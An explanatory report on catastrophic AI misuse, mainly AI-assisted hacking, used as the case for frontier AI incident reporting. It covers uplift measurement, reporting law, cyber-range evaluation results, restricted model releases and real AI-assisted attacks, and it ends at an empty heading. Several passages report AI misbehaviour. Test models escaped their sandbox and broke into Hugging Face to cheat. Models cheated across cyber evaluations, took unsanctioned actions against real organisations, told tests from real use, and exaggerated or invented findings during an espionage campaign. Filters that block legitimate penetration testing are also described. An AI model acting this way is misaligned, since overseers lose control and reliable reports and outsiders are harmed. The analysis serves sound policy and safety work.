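# AI-enabled cyberattacks and biological weapons as reasons for frontier AI incident reporting

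## What catastrophic misuse is and why governments want incident reports

Catastrophic misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is the deliberate use of an AI model to cause harm on a very large scale. Discussion centres on large cyberattacks and on biological weapons that kill many people. California and New York law define a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property loss, from one incident of a kind listed in the law. Both states and the European Union have passed laws requiring AI companies to report certain dangerous events to a public authority.

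The duty falls mainly on the developers of frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose models of their time. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so California uses the amount of training computation instead. Its law counts a model as a frontier model if the developer used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train it, including later fine-tuning (Carnegie Endowment, 2025).

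### Misuse, accident and loss of control

Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with the help of a model. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) give the example of an AI-assisted financial scam that took $25.6 million. They also list an accident, meaning harm that nobody intended, in which an AI system mistakenly deleted all of a company's code.

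Loss of control means that a model acts against or outside its operator's instructions, with no person directing the harm. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models in an internal cybersecurity test had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, where they obtained information that helped them cheat on the test. Carter Musheno recounts the episode in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, and treats it as an early case of loss of control. In the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) reserve the term for systems that operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. They judged in February that existing systems lacked the capabilities for that.

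Musheno points out that a model can be dangerous while doing exactly what its user asks. This makes misuse harder to cover in a reporting rule than a malfunction, which departs from what the developer intended, because a model that helps an attacker write code may be working properly.

### Uplift and its baseline

Uplift, the usual measure of a model's contribution to misuse, is how much better people do at a task with the model than with the best other resources available to them. A figure for uplift means little without a description of the resources people had when they worked without the model.

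Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10% of amateurs can complete a difficult technical task with a textbook, 30% with a search engine, and 60% with help from a friend who does such work professionally. With a new model, 60% can also complete it. The model's uplift is 50 percentage points over the textbook, 30 over the search engine, and zero over the friend. The right baseline depends on the attacker. Nearly everyone has a search engine, but few people know an expert who would help them commit a crime.

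In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) compare what people can do with an AI model to what they can do with search engines, public documents and ordinary software. They object that developers' safety tests often stop once a model has produced something harmful, without measuring what a motivated person could have done anyway. They propose an experiment with three arms: people with conventional tools, the model alone, and people working with the model. The model-only arm shows whether the people contributed anything or merely passed on its output. To measure uplift, they divide people's performance with the model by people's performance without it. A ratio of 1 means no uplift, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with the model.

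The ratio is easy to compare across tasks, but it doesn't show the starting success rate. It is 5 whether success rises from one in a million to five in a million or from 10% to 50%, so the absolute change in the success rate is more useful for estimating harm. If nobody succeeds without the model, the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning that the model has made a new kind of attacker possible.

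Published results show how much the comparison matters. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) ran more than 20,000 evaluations of whether text models would assist fraud, and concluded that most responses created no more risk than a basic internet search. But it graded the models' answers and did not measure how people performed when using the models. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 experiment with human participants, found that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet. The researchers also compared the novices with experts, which addresses the separate question of whether a model can substitute for training.

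The baseline for comparison also changes over time. Some developers give their control groups roughly the online resources of 2023, to keep AI out of the comparison. But search engines now include AI, and *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations, warns that a control group may unintentionally receive AI help. Comparing each new model only with its predecessor can also mislead, because each gain may look small while the total gain since 2023 becomes large. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends dropping the loose label "human uplift study" and stating the AI system, the outcome, the population and the comparison each time.

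### More attackers, or worse attacks

An AI model can increase danger by enabling people who previously could not do serious harm, or by helping people who already could to do more. The risk a model poses depends on who uses it. Musheno pictures each attacker climbing a ladder towards a gate, which represents a harmful outcome. Money, skill, materials and staff are rungs, and an AI model adds a few more. Those extra rungs may be enough for a trained laboratory worker to reach the gate but still leave a novice far below it.

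In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, modelled nine types of cyberattack by attackers of varying skill. It distinguished between AI making attacks more likely to succeed, making them more numerous, and letting attackers reach richer or better-defended targets. In seven of the nine models, the AI systems of the time raised the estimated harm. AI did not consistently favour either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers. The estimates came from experts and from language models playing experts, and the researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures. Still, the results give some reason to doubt the common assumption that AI mainly helps amateurs.

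### Expected harm

A simple expression brings these effects together:

expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) takes this structure from established risk management and estimates each term first without AI and then with it. AI adds attempts by making more people capable of them, raises the chance of success by giving attackers better help, and can increase the harm of each success by giving experts stronger tools.

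In another invented example, twenty groups a year attempt an attack that would kill 100,000 people, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success. Expected harm is 20 × 0.001 × 100,000, or 2,000 deaths a year. If an AI model raises the chance to 2 in 1,000, almost every attempt still fails, but expected harm doubles to 4,000 deaths a year. If a successful attack killed only 10 people, the same improvement would add 0.2 expected deaths a year. This is why researchers who worry about biological weapons care about increases in the chance of success that would look trivial in most other settings.

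The 2,000 deaths are an annual average, not a number that any actual year would show. In the example, an attack succeeds about once in 50 years without the model and once in 25 years with it. The chance of a decade without a successful attack is about 82% without the model and 67% with it, so ten years without one would be only weak evidence that the model had made no difference. Murray and colleagues face this shortage of data in practice. They note that the absence of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk, but the true risk could lie anywhere in a wide range below it.

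A tool with a reputation for working would probably attract more attempts, so changing one term in the multiplication while holding the others fixed can mislead. When the harm per success is very large, a guess about that number can also dominate the result.

### What an incident report contains

An incident is an event in which an AI system contributed to harm or to a breach specified in a rule. A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Usage varies. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) observe in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* that Wei and Heim count near misses as incidents, while the EU's definition of a reportable "serious incident" is based mainly on harm that has occurred.

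A reporting rule has to specify an event, a threshold that makes reporting compulsory, a deadline, a recipient and a use for the information. California's rule covers "critical safety incidents", and three of the four listed kinds count only if someone has already been harmed. The developer reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if the threat is imminent, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?*. The office will publish anonymised summaries from 2027, according to Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow*.

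Severity-based reporting thresholds require people to agree on how severe an event was, which is difficult. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two expert reviewers independently rated ten AI incidents. Their agreement on severity scored 0.31, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Ten incidents is a small sample, and counting deaths is easier than rating harm in general. But a developer deciding whether an event meets a threshold will often also have incomplete facts.

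### Emergency response and learning

Governments want incident reports mainly so that they can respond to emergencies and help companies learn from what went wrong. Officials who hear quickly about an attack can warn other targets, alert hospitals or ask a developer to cut off access, so an emergency report has to be fast, even if it is rough. Reports used for learning help explain why something happened so that other companies can prevent a repeat. They can take longer, but they need detail and should cover less serious events too. For severe incidents, Wei and Heim suggest phased reporting, in which the company sends a short early notice and completes it later.

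US aviation has separate channels for urgent reports and for learning. Federal regulations, published online in the eCFR, require an aircraft's operator to notify the National Transportation Safety Board immediately after an accident and file a written report within 10 days. The parallel with emergency response is loose because the board investigates crashes and does not rescue anyone, but the rule also requires people to report a grave event with almost no delay. For learning, pilots can report near misses to the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is run by NASA, an agency with no power to punish them. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, one pilot describes receiving identity protection and limited immunity in return for promptly disclosing an inadvertent violation.

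Near misses are valuable for learning partly because they are so common. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Nobody knows whether AI incidents follow similar proportions. The aviation model is also not easy to copy. When US railways set up a similar system, also under NASA, only 23 of about 800 companies joined.

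Governments may also want reports to hold companies responsible, but this can hinder learning because people who expect a fine have a reason to keep quiet. Some evidence does support mandatory reporting. Wei and Heim describe a study that linked mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general with a 10.1% average fall in identity-theft complaints, possibly because companies became more careful. A report leads to learning only if someone investigates. *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws* (LaRoche, 2026) points out that state AI laws do not specify what investigation must follow a report or what evidence developers must keep.

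### The evidence dilemma

Lawmakers have to write these rules before they know how large the danger is. In the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* (November 2026), Scott Singer and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma," a term Bengio and colleagues had also used. AI changes so quickly that acting early may entrench ineffective policies, while waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm. The worked example suggests that proof could take decades for rare and very deadly attacks. The dilemma is less acute for cyberattacks, where real cases are accumulating.

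Singer and colleagues think California's law can ease the dilemma because it generates evidence for later policy. Companies design their own precautions and disclose their reasoning, and public bodies check the claims, an approach that *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) had proposed. Incident reports are one source of this evidence, so their value depends heavily on where the reporting threshold is set.

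California officials said that the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the state's threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief that recommends mandatory reporting of near misses. Only one kind of critical safety incident in California requires no prior harm. It involves a model deceiving its own developer, so it does not cover a human attacker whose plan fails. In the invented example above, about twenty attempts a year would fail without triggering a report. The first report would come only once 100,000 people were dead, after roughly 50 years, or 25 with the model's help.

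## What tests show about AI and large-scale hacking

Attackers targeting a company's computer network usually find out what systems the company runs, get into one, look around from there, obtain wider permissions, and move from machine to machine until they reach something worth stealing or disrupting. UK AISI built a test called The Last Ones around this sequence. The Decoder, a technology news site, describes the test as having 32 steps and nine milestones, running from reconnaissance to takeover of the whole network.

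Skilled labour limits how many intrusions a group can carry out. Every network is different, and when something fails, an experienced person has to work out why. Most people who would like to attack a company don't have the skill to compromise a network like The Last Ones. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) estimates that it would take a human about 20 hours. At that rate, five specialists each working 160 hours a month could compromise about 40 such networks a month.

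Reliability is also very important when an attack has many steps. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker gets one try at each of 32 steps and has the same chance of success at each. The attacker would finish the whole chain about 3% of the time with a 90% chance per step, 19% with a 95% chance, and 72% with a 99% chance. Real attackers can retry, and some steps are much harder than others, but the example helps explain how a modest improvement in a model can take it from almost never finishing an attack to usually finishing.

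### The scaling argument

If software can do the skilled part of an intrusion, attacking each target costs less. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the median run by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, the hardest of AISI's simulated networks, cost $168 and took 15.4 hours. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computation, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). At these prices, criminals might attack targets that were not previously worth a week of a specialist's time, such as a small clinic or a town council.

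Automation also shortens the time defenders have. When a software maker publishes a fix, it reveals that older copies have a flaw, and customers have to install the fix before attackers exploit it. IANS's *Anthropic Releases ‘Fable 5’ as Guardrailed Version of Mythos* (2026), a briefing for security managers, recommends cutting the deadline for installing fixes to hours or days. Many organisations will struggle to do that, because engineers want to test updates that could break equipment a hospital or factory depends on. Defenders also have less time to respond once attackers are inside the network, since a 15-hour intrusion that begins on Friday evening is over long before staff return on Monday.

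One group can also attack many targets at once, because it can run as many copies of a model as it can pay for. An attack that cost 10,000 companies $100,000 each would cause $1 billion in damage, the amount used in the California and New York definitions of catastrophic risk. However, 10,000 break-ins might not legally count as one incident. In 2026 University of Toronto researchers demonstrated an AI-driven program that spreads itself from computer to computer.

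Harm may not grow as fast as the number of attacks. Breaking in is only part of most crimes, and a ransom gang still has to negotiate, collect the money and launder it. Running many attacks at once gives defenders more chances to notice one and warn everyone else. Defenders can also use the same models to check their own systems first. Automation very probably raises the number of attempts in the expected-harm calculation, but its effect on the chance of success depends on how well models perform against working defences.

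### Puzzle contests

Evaluators often start with capture-the-flag puzzles, which come from human hacking competitions. The model must find and return secret text hidden in a small program, file or website. Scores have risen quickly. Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows “unprecedented” attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* quotes AISI's April 2026 statement that the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks two years earlier. No model could complete expert-level puzzles before April 2025. AISI found that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 73% of them a year later.

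Still, solving puzzles is weak evidence that a model could attack a company. Ghanem (2025), in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, objected that such puzzles are unrealistic, not very complex, and poor at representing the monitoring that real defenders do. Puzzles are also designed to have a solution, and a model can guess wrong many times without setting off an alarm or losing access.

AISI also tracks progress by estimating the length of tasks a model can complete on its own, measured by the time a human expert would need. Within five months, AISI cut its estimate of how long this length takes to double from 8 months to 4.7. At the new rate, tasks would get about 5.9 times as long in a year, rather than about 2.8 times. AISI notes that METR, a research non-profit, estimated a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks in general.

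### Tests of finding software flaws

In other tests, a model must find a security flaw in a piece of software. Some of these tests also require it to build an exploit, a working attack that uses the flaw. Building an exploit is stronger evidence of danger than only finding the flaw.

Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test measures how many published software flaws a model can find again. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, found 89.6% of 1,829 flaws, while Claude Opus 5.5 found 81.3% with its safeguards off (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*). Claude Fable 5.2, the public version, is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards.

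Published flaws are convenient for testing because the evaluator already knows the right answer, but a model may have read about them during training. OpenAI's results for GPT-6 Astra suggest this could matter a lot. The model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a public test of building exploits, but 39.0% on a version that uses flaws from the previous three months, as noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports. It scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, a harder test. Memory may explain part of the drop on the newer flaws, but those flaws may also be more difficult, and the scores alone don't show how much each factor contributed.

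Tests that are too easy hide differences between models. Anthropic later wrote that when it released Mythos Preview in April 2026, no public exploit test was hard enough to measure what the model could do. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, thinks this is one reason some people believed that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Another is that some of them had tested an early version of the model. Epoch AI concluded from newer, harder tests that the jump in exploiting flaws was real. It was less sure about the jump in finding them, because the defenders who reported more flaws had also spent more on looking, according to a summary of its analysis by jc-aiwiki.

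In all of these tests, nobody watches the target's logs or installs a fix partway through. The model also faces no consequences for causing a crash that would alert a real owner.

### Simulated company networks

UK AISI tests models on cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks. It gives a model a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and leaves it to work through many steps without help. AISI records whether the model reaches the goal and how many steps it completes, so even a failed attempt shows how far the model got.

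The ranges that UK AISI used in the spring of 2026 were easier to attack than most companies' networks. AISI explains that they simulated small, undefended networks and that the model began with access to them. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish The Last Ones, and it completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. A later version of Mythos Preview finished more often and also solved Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. In July, AISI judged that Claude Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside them. Onyx Digital's *It was in the system card* quotes this judgement from the model's *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

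AISI then built harder ranges. One of these, Zero Energy, simulates a company that does sensitive commercial research, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Models start with no login details for the company's network and receive only the objective. In the first results, published on December 1, 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) reports. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older OpenAI model, failed every time.

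| Range | Model | Attempts that reached the goal | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first test | 3 of 10 | AISI |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 | UK AISI |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 5 | 8 of 10 | Onyx Digital |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 | UK AISI |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | AISI |
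| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | EconoTimes |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | EconoTimes |

The samples are small, so the perfect score doesn't prove perfect reliability. A model that succeeded 78% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of winning 12 times in a row. Differences such as 6 of 10 against 8 of 10 could easily be luck, but the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol and the two Astra models is much too large to be. AISI had expected the range to remain unsolved "for a lot longer," according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

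The December 1 results covered only OpenAI models, so they cannot be used to rank Google's Gemini 4 or Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 against GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI expects to test frontier models from other developers.

### Gaps between the ranges and a real attack

Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team or incident response. AISI turned off some Windows protections that did not work well in the simulation, and it used software updates from before September 2026. A configuration error also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Zorz notes that, unlike most companies' networks, this one had no cloud services, real users or accumulated old systems. Not all of these differences made the range easier to attack than a real network, since old and forgotten systems often help attackers.

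The absence of defenders is probably the most important gap. In a real network, an attacker who is noticed may lose access within the hour, while a model in a test range with no defenders can keep trying. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, the model was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at attacking but hardly any better at evasion, which means getting past defences unnoticed. On short challenges, GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% at simulated network attacks and 100% at finding and exploiting flaws, compared with 94% and 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On evasion, GPT-6 Astra scored 52% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%.

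Irregular concluded that GPT-6 Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The same model beat Zero Energy, a test range that news reports also describe as hardened, in every completed run. The two evaluators evidently tested different levels of defence, and neither result necessarily applies to every well-protected company.

Some features of the tests lower the scores. AISI acknowledges in its technical report that better supporting software, a bigger budget or a person steering the model could improve the results. AISI has also found that raising the limit on computation changes both the difficulty of the tasks that models can solve and how fast the frontier appears to move. A ranking made under a low limit could therefore understate what a well-funded attacker would get from the same model.

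AISI tested the models working alone, so the Zero Energy runs don't measure uplift. But they do show that an attacker may not need much skill if a model can complete the whole intrusion from a stated goal.

Cheating can inflate scores. AISI found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so evaluators have to check how a model reached its goal before they count a success. Some models have gone outside the test, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. In an AISI exercise with seven models and 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Bengio and colleagues warn that tests could also miss dangerous capabilities before release, because models increasingly distinguish tests from real use.

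The ranges are good evidence that the newest models can plan and complete a long intrusion against a moderately defended network when no defenders respond. They are much weaker evidence about how the models would perform against a company with an alert security team. *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has nonetheless told organisations to reassess their resilience now.

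### Restricted releases and early access for defenders

The Zero Energy models ran without the cyber safeguards that apply to the public versions. As Thesis9 points out, the result does not show that anyone with a subscription could break into a real company. The danger a capable model adds therefore depends partly on who can use it and what its developer blocks.

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but did not offer it to the public. It gave access only to a limited group of cyber defenders and companies that provide critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. Anthropic restricted access because the model could find and exploit serious flaws, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The institute argues that policymakers should also treat the release as a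 warning about loss of control, because a capable model with a difficult goal and weakly enforced limits may do things that no user requested.

In June Anthropic released the next model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was open to everyone, with safeguards that, according to IANS, passed sensitive questions about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 used the same underlying model but was available only to vetted users. In August Anthropic began to let more defenders benefit from Mythos 5 without direct access to it. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* argues that a malicious user can try to steer a model towards harm in a conversation, but has far less opportunity to do so if the system returns only a fix or a security alert.

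Blocking requests by subject also hinders legitimate work, because defenders and attackers often make the same requests. Fable's filters block both exploit building and penetration testing, in which a company pays specialists to attack its own network. Pogorelec reports that Fable 5.2 blocked about 60% fewer cybersecurity requests than Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that Anthropic maintains the safeguards are as robust as before. The drop is an improvement if all the blocks removed were unnecessary, but the number of blocks alone can't establish that. Organisations that need the blocked functions for legitimate work can apply for Mythos 5.2 through a verification programme, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

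OpenAI faced a similar decision in August. Under its internal rules, a model reaches the "Critical" threshold for hacking ability if it can find unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, had reached this threshold.

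OpenAI released the model with stronger safeguards. It is the company's first to reach the Critical threshold, according to Gooding in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*. In OpenAI's tests that try to trick a model into giving forbidden cyber assistance, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Because it still failed to refuse 8.5% of requests, the refusal rate alone would be weak protection against a persistent attacker. OpenAI also sets stricter limits for accounts it considers higher risk, which can catch some of what the model lets through.

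Early access has helped defenders. Models in the Mythos family helped to uncover 271 security flaws in the Firefox web browser, some up to 20 years old, according to Space Daily's *Claude Fable 5 is the first Mythos-class AI released to the public* (2026). Brian Grinstead, an engineer at Mozilla, which makes Firefox, told Pogorelec that each round of work with Claude models had left fewer and subtler bugs to find. Even so, Mozilla found roughly twice as many with Mythos 5.2 as with Mythos 5.1.

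The Firefox result shows why a head start helps defenders but may not be enough. If defenders find a flaw first, attackers can no longer use it once everyone has installed the fix. But if each new model finds flaws that the last one missed, defenders have to repeat the search with each one. Mozilla has engineers who can do this and a browser that updates itself, but many organisations run old software whose makers have neither the staff nor the money to re-examine it every few months.

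### Why the open-weight time lag matters

Restricted access works only while the developer controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, remove its safeguards and run it privately, and the developer cannot recall it. Such models also have benefits, including private use, adaptation to special tasks and some kinds of safety research. For cyber risk, their lag behind the best closed models matters most, because it is roughly the time defenders have to prepare before the same abilities become available without safeguards.

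Through most of 2025, leading open-weight models were about 6 to 10 months behind closed models on AISI's cyber tests. In July 2026, AISI estimated the gap at 4 to 7 months, based on the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

The newest comparison fits that estimate. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on December 8, compares an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI with Anthropic's model from June 2026. Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October, four months after Mythos 5, and published its weights in November. The two models performed comparably on three new ranges with stronger security than the earlier ones. On one of these, Kimi K3.1 Pro reached the goal in 3 of 10 attempts and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). A difference of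 one success means nothing with so few attempts, but it is striking that an open-weight model performed as well as Mythos 5. Kimi K3.1 Pro refused none of the tasks, so AISI did not need to get around any safeguards.

Neither model solved Zero Energy, but GPT-6 Astra, which dates from September 2026, did. If open-weight models stay 4 to 7 months behind, one with similar ability would appear between January and April 2027. This estimate extrapolates from only a few models, and the ability to solve Zero Energy may be harder to copy than earlier advances. Hospitals and water companies would still be unwise to plan on having much longer than that.

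Open weights also remove a source of incident reports. A company that runs its own model can watch for suspicious use and notify the authorities. Moonshot AI cannot monitor copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro that run on other people's computers, so a victim or an investigator would have to be the first to report an attack that used one.

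## Cyberattacks carried out with AI so far

Real attacks are harder to study than attacks on test networks because nobody involved sees the whole event. An AI company can read an attacker's exchanges with its model but usually sees little of the damage. A victim knows what it lost but may not be able to tell from its logs whether a person or a model issued the commands. Police and security agencies hear from many victims but publish few details about individual cases.

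### Data extortion in July 2025

In July 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort money from them. The victims included healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the attacker threatened to publish the files instead of encrypting them and charging for the key as ransom gangs often do. The Japan Times (2025) reports that demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in cryptocurrency, though Anthropic said some were higher.

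Nearly all public information about the case comes from Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025). The company did not say what percentage of the work Claude did. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said in an interview quoted by OODA Loop that Claude was "executing the operation end-to-end." The attacker set the goal and wrote standing instructions. Claude looked for ways into the victims' systems, helped decide which data to take, and drafted ransom notes, using the victims' financial records to suggest an amount.

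Klein argued that one person can now do what might once have taken a team of skilled attackers. The case doesn't show how much the model helped, because nobody knows how far this person would have got with ordinary hacking software. The same Anthropic report describes a ransomware seller who, in the company's judgement, could not have built working malware without Claude. If both accounts are right, the model saved the first criminal labour and gave the ransomware seller a new ability.

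### Espionage in September 2025

Anthropic detected a larger campaign in September 2025 and attributed it with "high confidence" to a group backed by the Chinese state. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government. According to SecureWorld (2025), they used Claude Code to automate 80–90% of the work, from reconnaissance to gathering data to steal. *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) estimates that people stepped in at four to six important decisions per campaign, such as whether to move from reconnaissance to breaking in. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic did not name the victims or estimate the damage, and the financial harm from stolen secrets is hard to measure.

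The 80–90% figure is the share of steps that the model carried out. If the model also did 80% of the work measured in hours, a group could run five times as many campaigns with the same staff, and at 90% it could run ten times as many. The real gain was probably smaller, because people had to check the model's output. Anthropic acknowledged that Claude often exaggerated what it had found and sometimes invented results, such as passwords that did not work.

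Outside researchers doubted parts of the account, and Dan Goodin collected several of their objections for Ars Technica in *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025). Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, found it hard to believe that the model worked so reliably for attackers when it often refuses or misleads legitimate users. Goodin pointed out that few of the attacks worked, so the attackers might have done better with more human involvement. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces, such as network addresses, that let other defenders search their systems for the same intruder.

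Tentler's doubt looks weaker now that models can finish a whole test network unaided, although those models are about a year newer. Beaumont's objection still applies, because without such traces outsiders can confirm neither the attribution to China nor the 80–90% figure. Anthropic also had to correct its announcement of the attack from thousands of requests per second to thousands in total, often several per second.

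The November 2025 report covered one group, while Anthropic's misuse report of September 2026 has labels for 37. Better monitoring could explain some of the increase.

### The rise of autumn 2026

In June 2026 the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform hacking within months. Software makers then issued security fixes at record rates, but attacks had not risen comparably by late September, according to Martin (2026) in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*.

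On November 24 the UK's NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency attributed the rise to attackers using "agentic offensive frameworks", which are programs that let a model operate ordinary security-testing tools. Attackers paired these with cheap open-weight models or with illegally resold access to closed ones. Some attacks caused downtime, and others left the attacker with a foothold for later use (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

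The NCSC did not consider the attacks novel, because none of the weaknesses was new and a typical attacker could already get every tool the AI agents used. The agency thought the frameworks helped because they work faster than people, search exhaustively, learn immediately from failures and cost little to run. It said ordinary good practice would prevent "nearly everything" it had seen. The frameworks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect for now, but the NCSC warned that future versions may be built for stealth.

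The framework receiving the most attention is ARTEX, an open-source program for authorised security testing that appeared in July 2026. Criminals began to misuse it within weeks. ThreatRoundup (2026) relays a count of 8,427 ARTEX control panels visible on the internet between June and late November. About 90% of them first appeared after October 8, when ARTEX disappeared from GitHub, which had hosted its code. This shows that a takedown achieves little once people have copies. Some of the panels belong to researchers and legitimate testers, so the total isn't a count of attackers.

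The FBI issued an alert about ARTEX on November 13 and a broader warning on December 5. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026) describes campaigns since at least October against critical infrastructure worldwide, including government and law enforcement. An executive order directs agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence," according to Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026), so the phrase doesn't indicate how capable the models were. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said the same week that it had responded to "numerous" attacks involving automated AI tools.

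The FBI did not name any victims or say how many incidents there were. ThreatRoundup notes that people still choose the targets and supervise the tools. These tools therefore act less independently than GPT-6.2 Astra did on Zero Energy.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, against fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is roughly eight times the earlier daily rate. Many of the breaches are thought to involve AI. However, the total also includes breaches that did not, and one break-in at a supplier can lead many of its customers to file reports.

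It is hard to tell how much of the autumn rise consists of extra attacks. A criminal who switches from manual work to ARTEX increases the number of AI-assisted attacks without increasing the total. According to *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026), experts had not seen, as late as November 3, a rise in the exploitation of software flaws to match the surge in flaws found. Investigators also recognise AI partly by its speed and noise, so they probably miss careful users. A real increase is likely because British, American and Japanese authorities agree, but its size is unknown.

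### The November outages

A run of technology failures in mid-November 2026 shows how easily people can blame AI too soon. Between November 11 and 17, Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency had outages, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights nationwide. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) that the government and the companies had no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the failures.

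Officials blamed technical faults for most of the disruptions, but Skinner notes that the Department of Agriculture reported a cybersecurity incident. AI may also have contributed indirectly. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to urgent patching, and organisations are patching more because AI has found so many flaws. Such an outage is not an AI-enabled attack, since its immediate cause was a repair.

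### The Binance theft

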